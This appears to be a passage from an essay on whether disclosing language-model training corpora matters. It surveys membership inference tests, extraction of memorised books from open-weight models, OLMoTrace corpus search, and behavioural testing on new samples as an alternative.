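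*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had published the training text in the order of training. This allowed a fair comparison between texts that a partly trained version of each model had already been trained on and texts that came later in the same shuffled order. None of six well-known tests for telling the two apart did significantly better than guessing on any of five models. Given one text of each kind, the best test would pick the one used in training about 51% of the time.

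In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a test that takes much more computation. They trained over 4,000 small models on different parts of a corpus to learn how a model responds to text it was trained on and text it wasn't. Under typical training conditions, the test's success on the same measure stayed just below 70%. It reached 74% when a model was trained twice on half as much text. An outsider would have trouble running such a test on a closed model, because it requires training comparison models on similar data.

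*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why these attacks perform poorly. A text that appears only once among billions in training leaves little trace in the model. New texts also overlap so much with those in the corpus that membership becomes unclear. If the corpus lacks a news article but contains the press release that the journalist copied, it is hard to say whether the article should count as part of the data.

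Researchers can properly validate a membership test only on models whose training data are open, and for those models they can search the data for the text instead.

### Memorised books

Long passages that a model can reproduce word for word are much better evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages from 200 books in 14 models with public weights. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% for each token.

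A model is extremely unlikely to reach this threshold by chance. In a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had not said whether they used Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the 200 came. Cooper and colleagues found memorised passages in all three models and concluded that each had very likely been trained on at least parts of some of these books.

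Extracting memorised text from a model can reveal undisclosed training data, but it can't show that a book was absent. Llama 3.1 was trained on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, yet less than 0.4% of the book could be extracted. A memorised passage may also come from a website that quotes the book. So a list of memorised books is a poor guide to how much of a corpus consists of books.

For closed models, researchers can compare the output with public text, but they can't confirm that a matching text was in the training data.

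### What open models have settled

When the corpus is public, anyone can check whether a model's response matches text in it. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens for passages that match a response word for word. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program goes to where the phrase would be in the list and looks at the neighbouring entries. Searching for matches to a whole response takes about 4.5 seconds.

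Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's output and a training document does not show that the document caused the output, and one of their examples supports this. OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of the calculation in the post-training data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is a textbook calculation, and the model still had to select it for this problem.

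Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built a faster version and measured how much three open base models, including Olmo 3, copy from their training data. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 or more tokens of training text. With no prompt, the models generally copied about as much as when they were given the beginnings of training documents, or more. Most of the copied text was licences, computer code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. How much these models copy can therefore be measured, but the amount depends on the prompt, and chatbots may behave differently.

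These searches miss reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to trace longer pieces of code to their source once the variables were renamed. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model to report which dataset an answer came from. Only a developer can do this, because it requires labels in the training data.

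To show that a feature of a corpus causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the corpus and train again. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) did this for a task in which models compare two things. Changing the composition of the data changed which phases of learning the models went through, and when. The same phases also appeared in OLMo 2 models trained on ordinary text.

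### Testing behaviour instead

The best reply to the argument from non-disclosure is that one can test a model directly on the population one cares about.

A hospital can test how well a model summarises discharge letters in Polish without knowing how much Polish the corpus contained. It could take a random sample of 400 letters written after the model's training data were collected and have doctors check the summaries. If 90% are acceptable, the true rate for such letters is probably within about three percentage points of that.

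This makes it possible to judge how well a model fits a stated population without seeing the corpus. It also partly shows whose language a model reflects, because the hospital can test letters by different groups of doctors separately and see whose writing the model handles badly. But the hospital can't tell from these tests whether the corpus or the post-training is responsible for the poor results.

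New test items also help to separate recall from generalisation, since the model can't have memorised them. If it scores 80% on an old test and 60% on new items of the same difficulty, we can estimate from the formula that it had memorised about half of the old ones. Shallow generalisation can still inflate the new score if the items follow a familiar pattern. That is a problem for someone who takes the score as a measure of general reasoning, but not for the hospital, because its future letters will follow that pattern too.

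Some kinds of text are no longer being written. A historian who wants to know how well a model dates nineteenth-century letters can't test it on new ones, and any published letter may be in the corpus, so she would need unpublished letters from an archive.

Behavioural tests are least useful for explaining a weakness. If the summaries are poor, the hospital still won't know whether the corpus had too little medical Polish or the model failed to learn from what was there.

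### Would the whole corpus help?

Another reply is that disclosing the corpus would achieve little, because nobody could read it. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining text at 250 words a minute would take about 45,000 years, counting each token as a word.

Nobody has to read the whole corpus. A random sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate the share in any language to within about three percentage points. A search index can show whether a particular sentence occurs. Building one for Olmo 3's pretraining data took Barmina and colleagues 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

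Even a complete corpus isn't enough to predict what a model will do, so people with all of Olmo 3's data still have to test the model. Books3 contained both *Sandman Slim* and Harry Potter, but its contents alone don't show which of them Llama would memorise. Post-training can also change how a model writes without any change to the pretraining corpus.

This reply holds for claims about how an assistant behaves, and for claims about its target if that target is whatever its makers approve, because neither depends on what is in the pretraining data. It doesn't help anyone decide whether the model recalled a correct answer or why it got one wrong. Those questions are about explaining an answer the model has already given, and the corpus is very useful for that, even though nobody can use it to predict whether the model will make a mistake.
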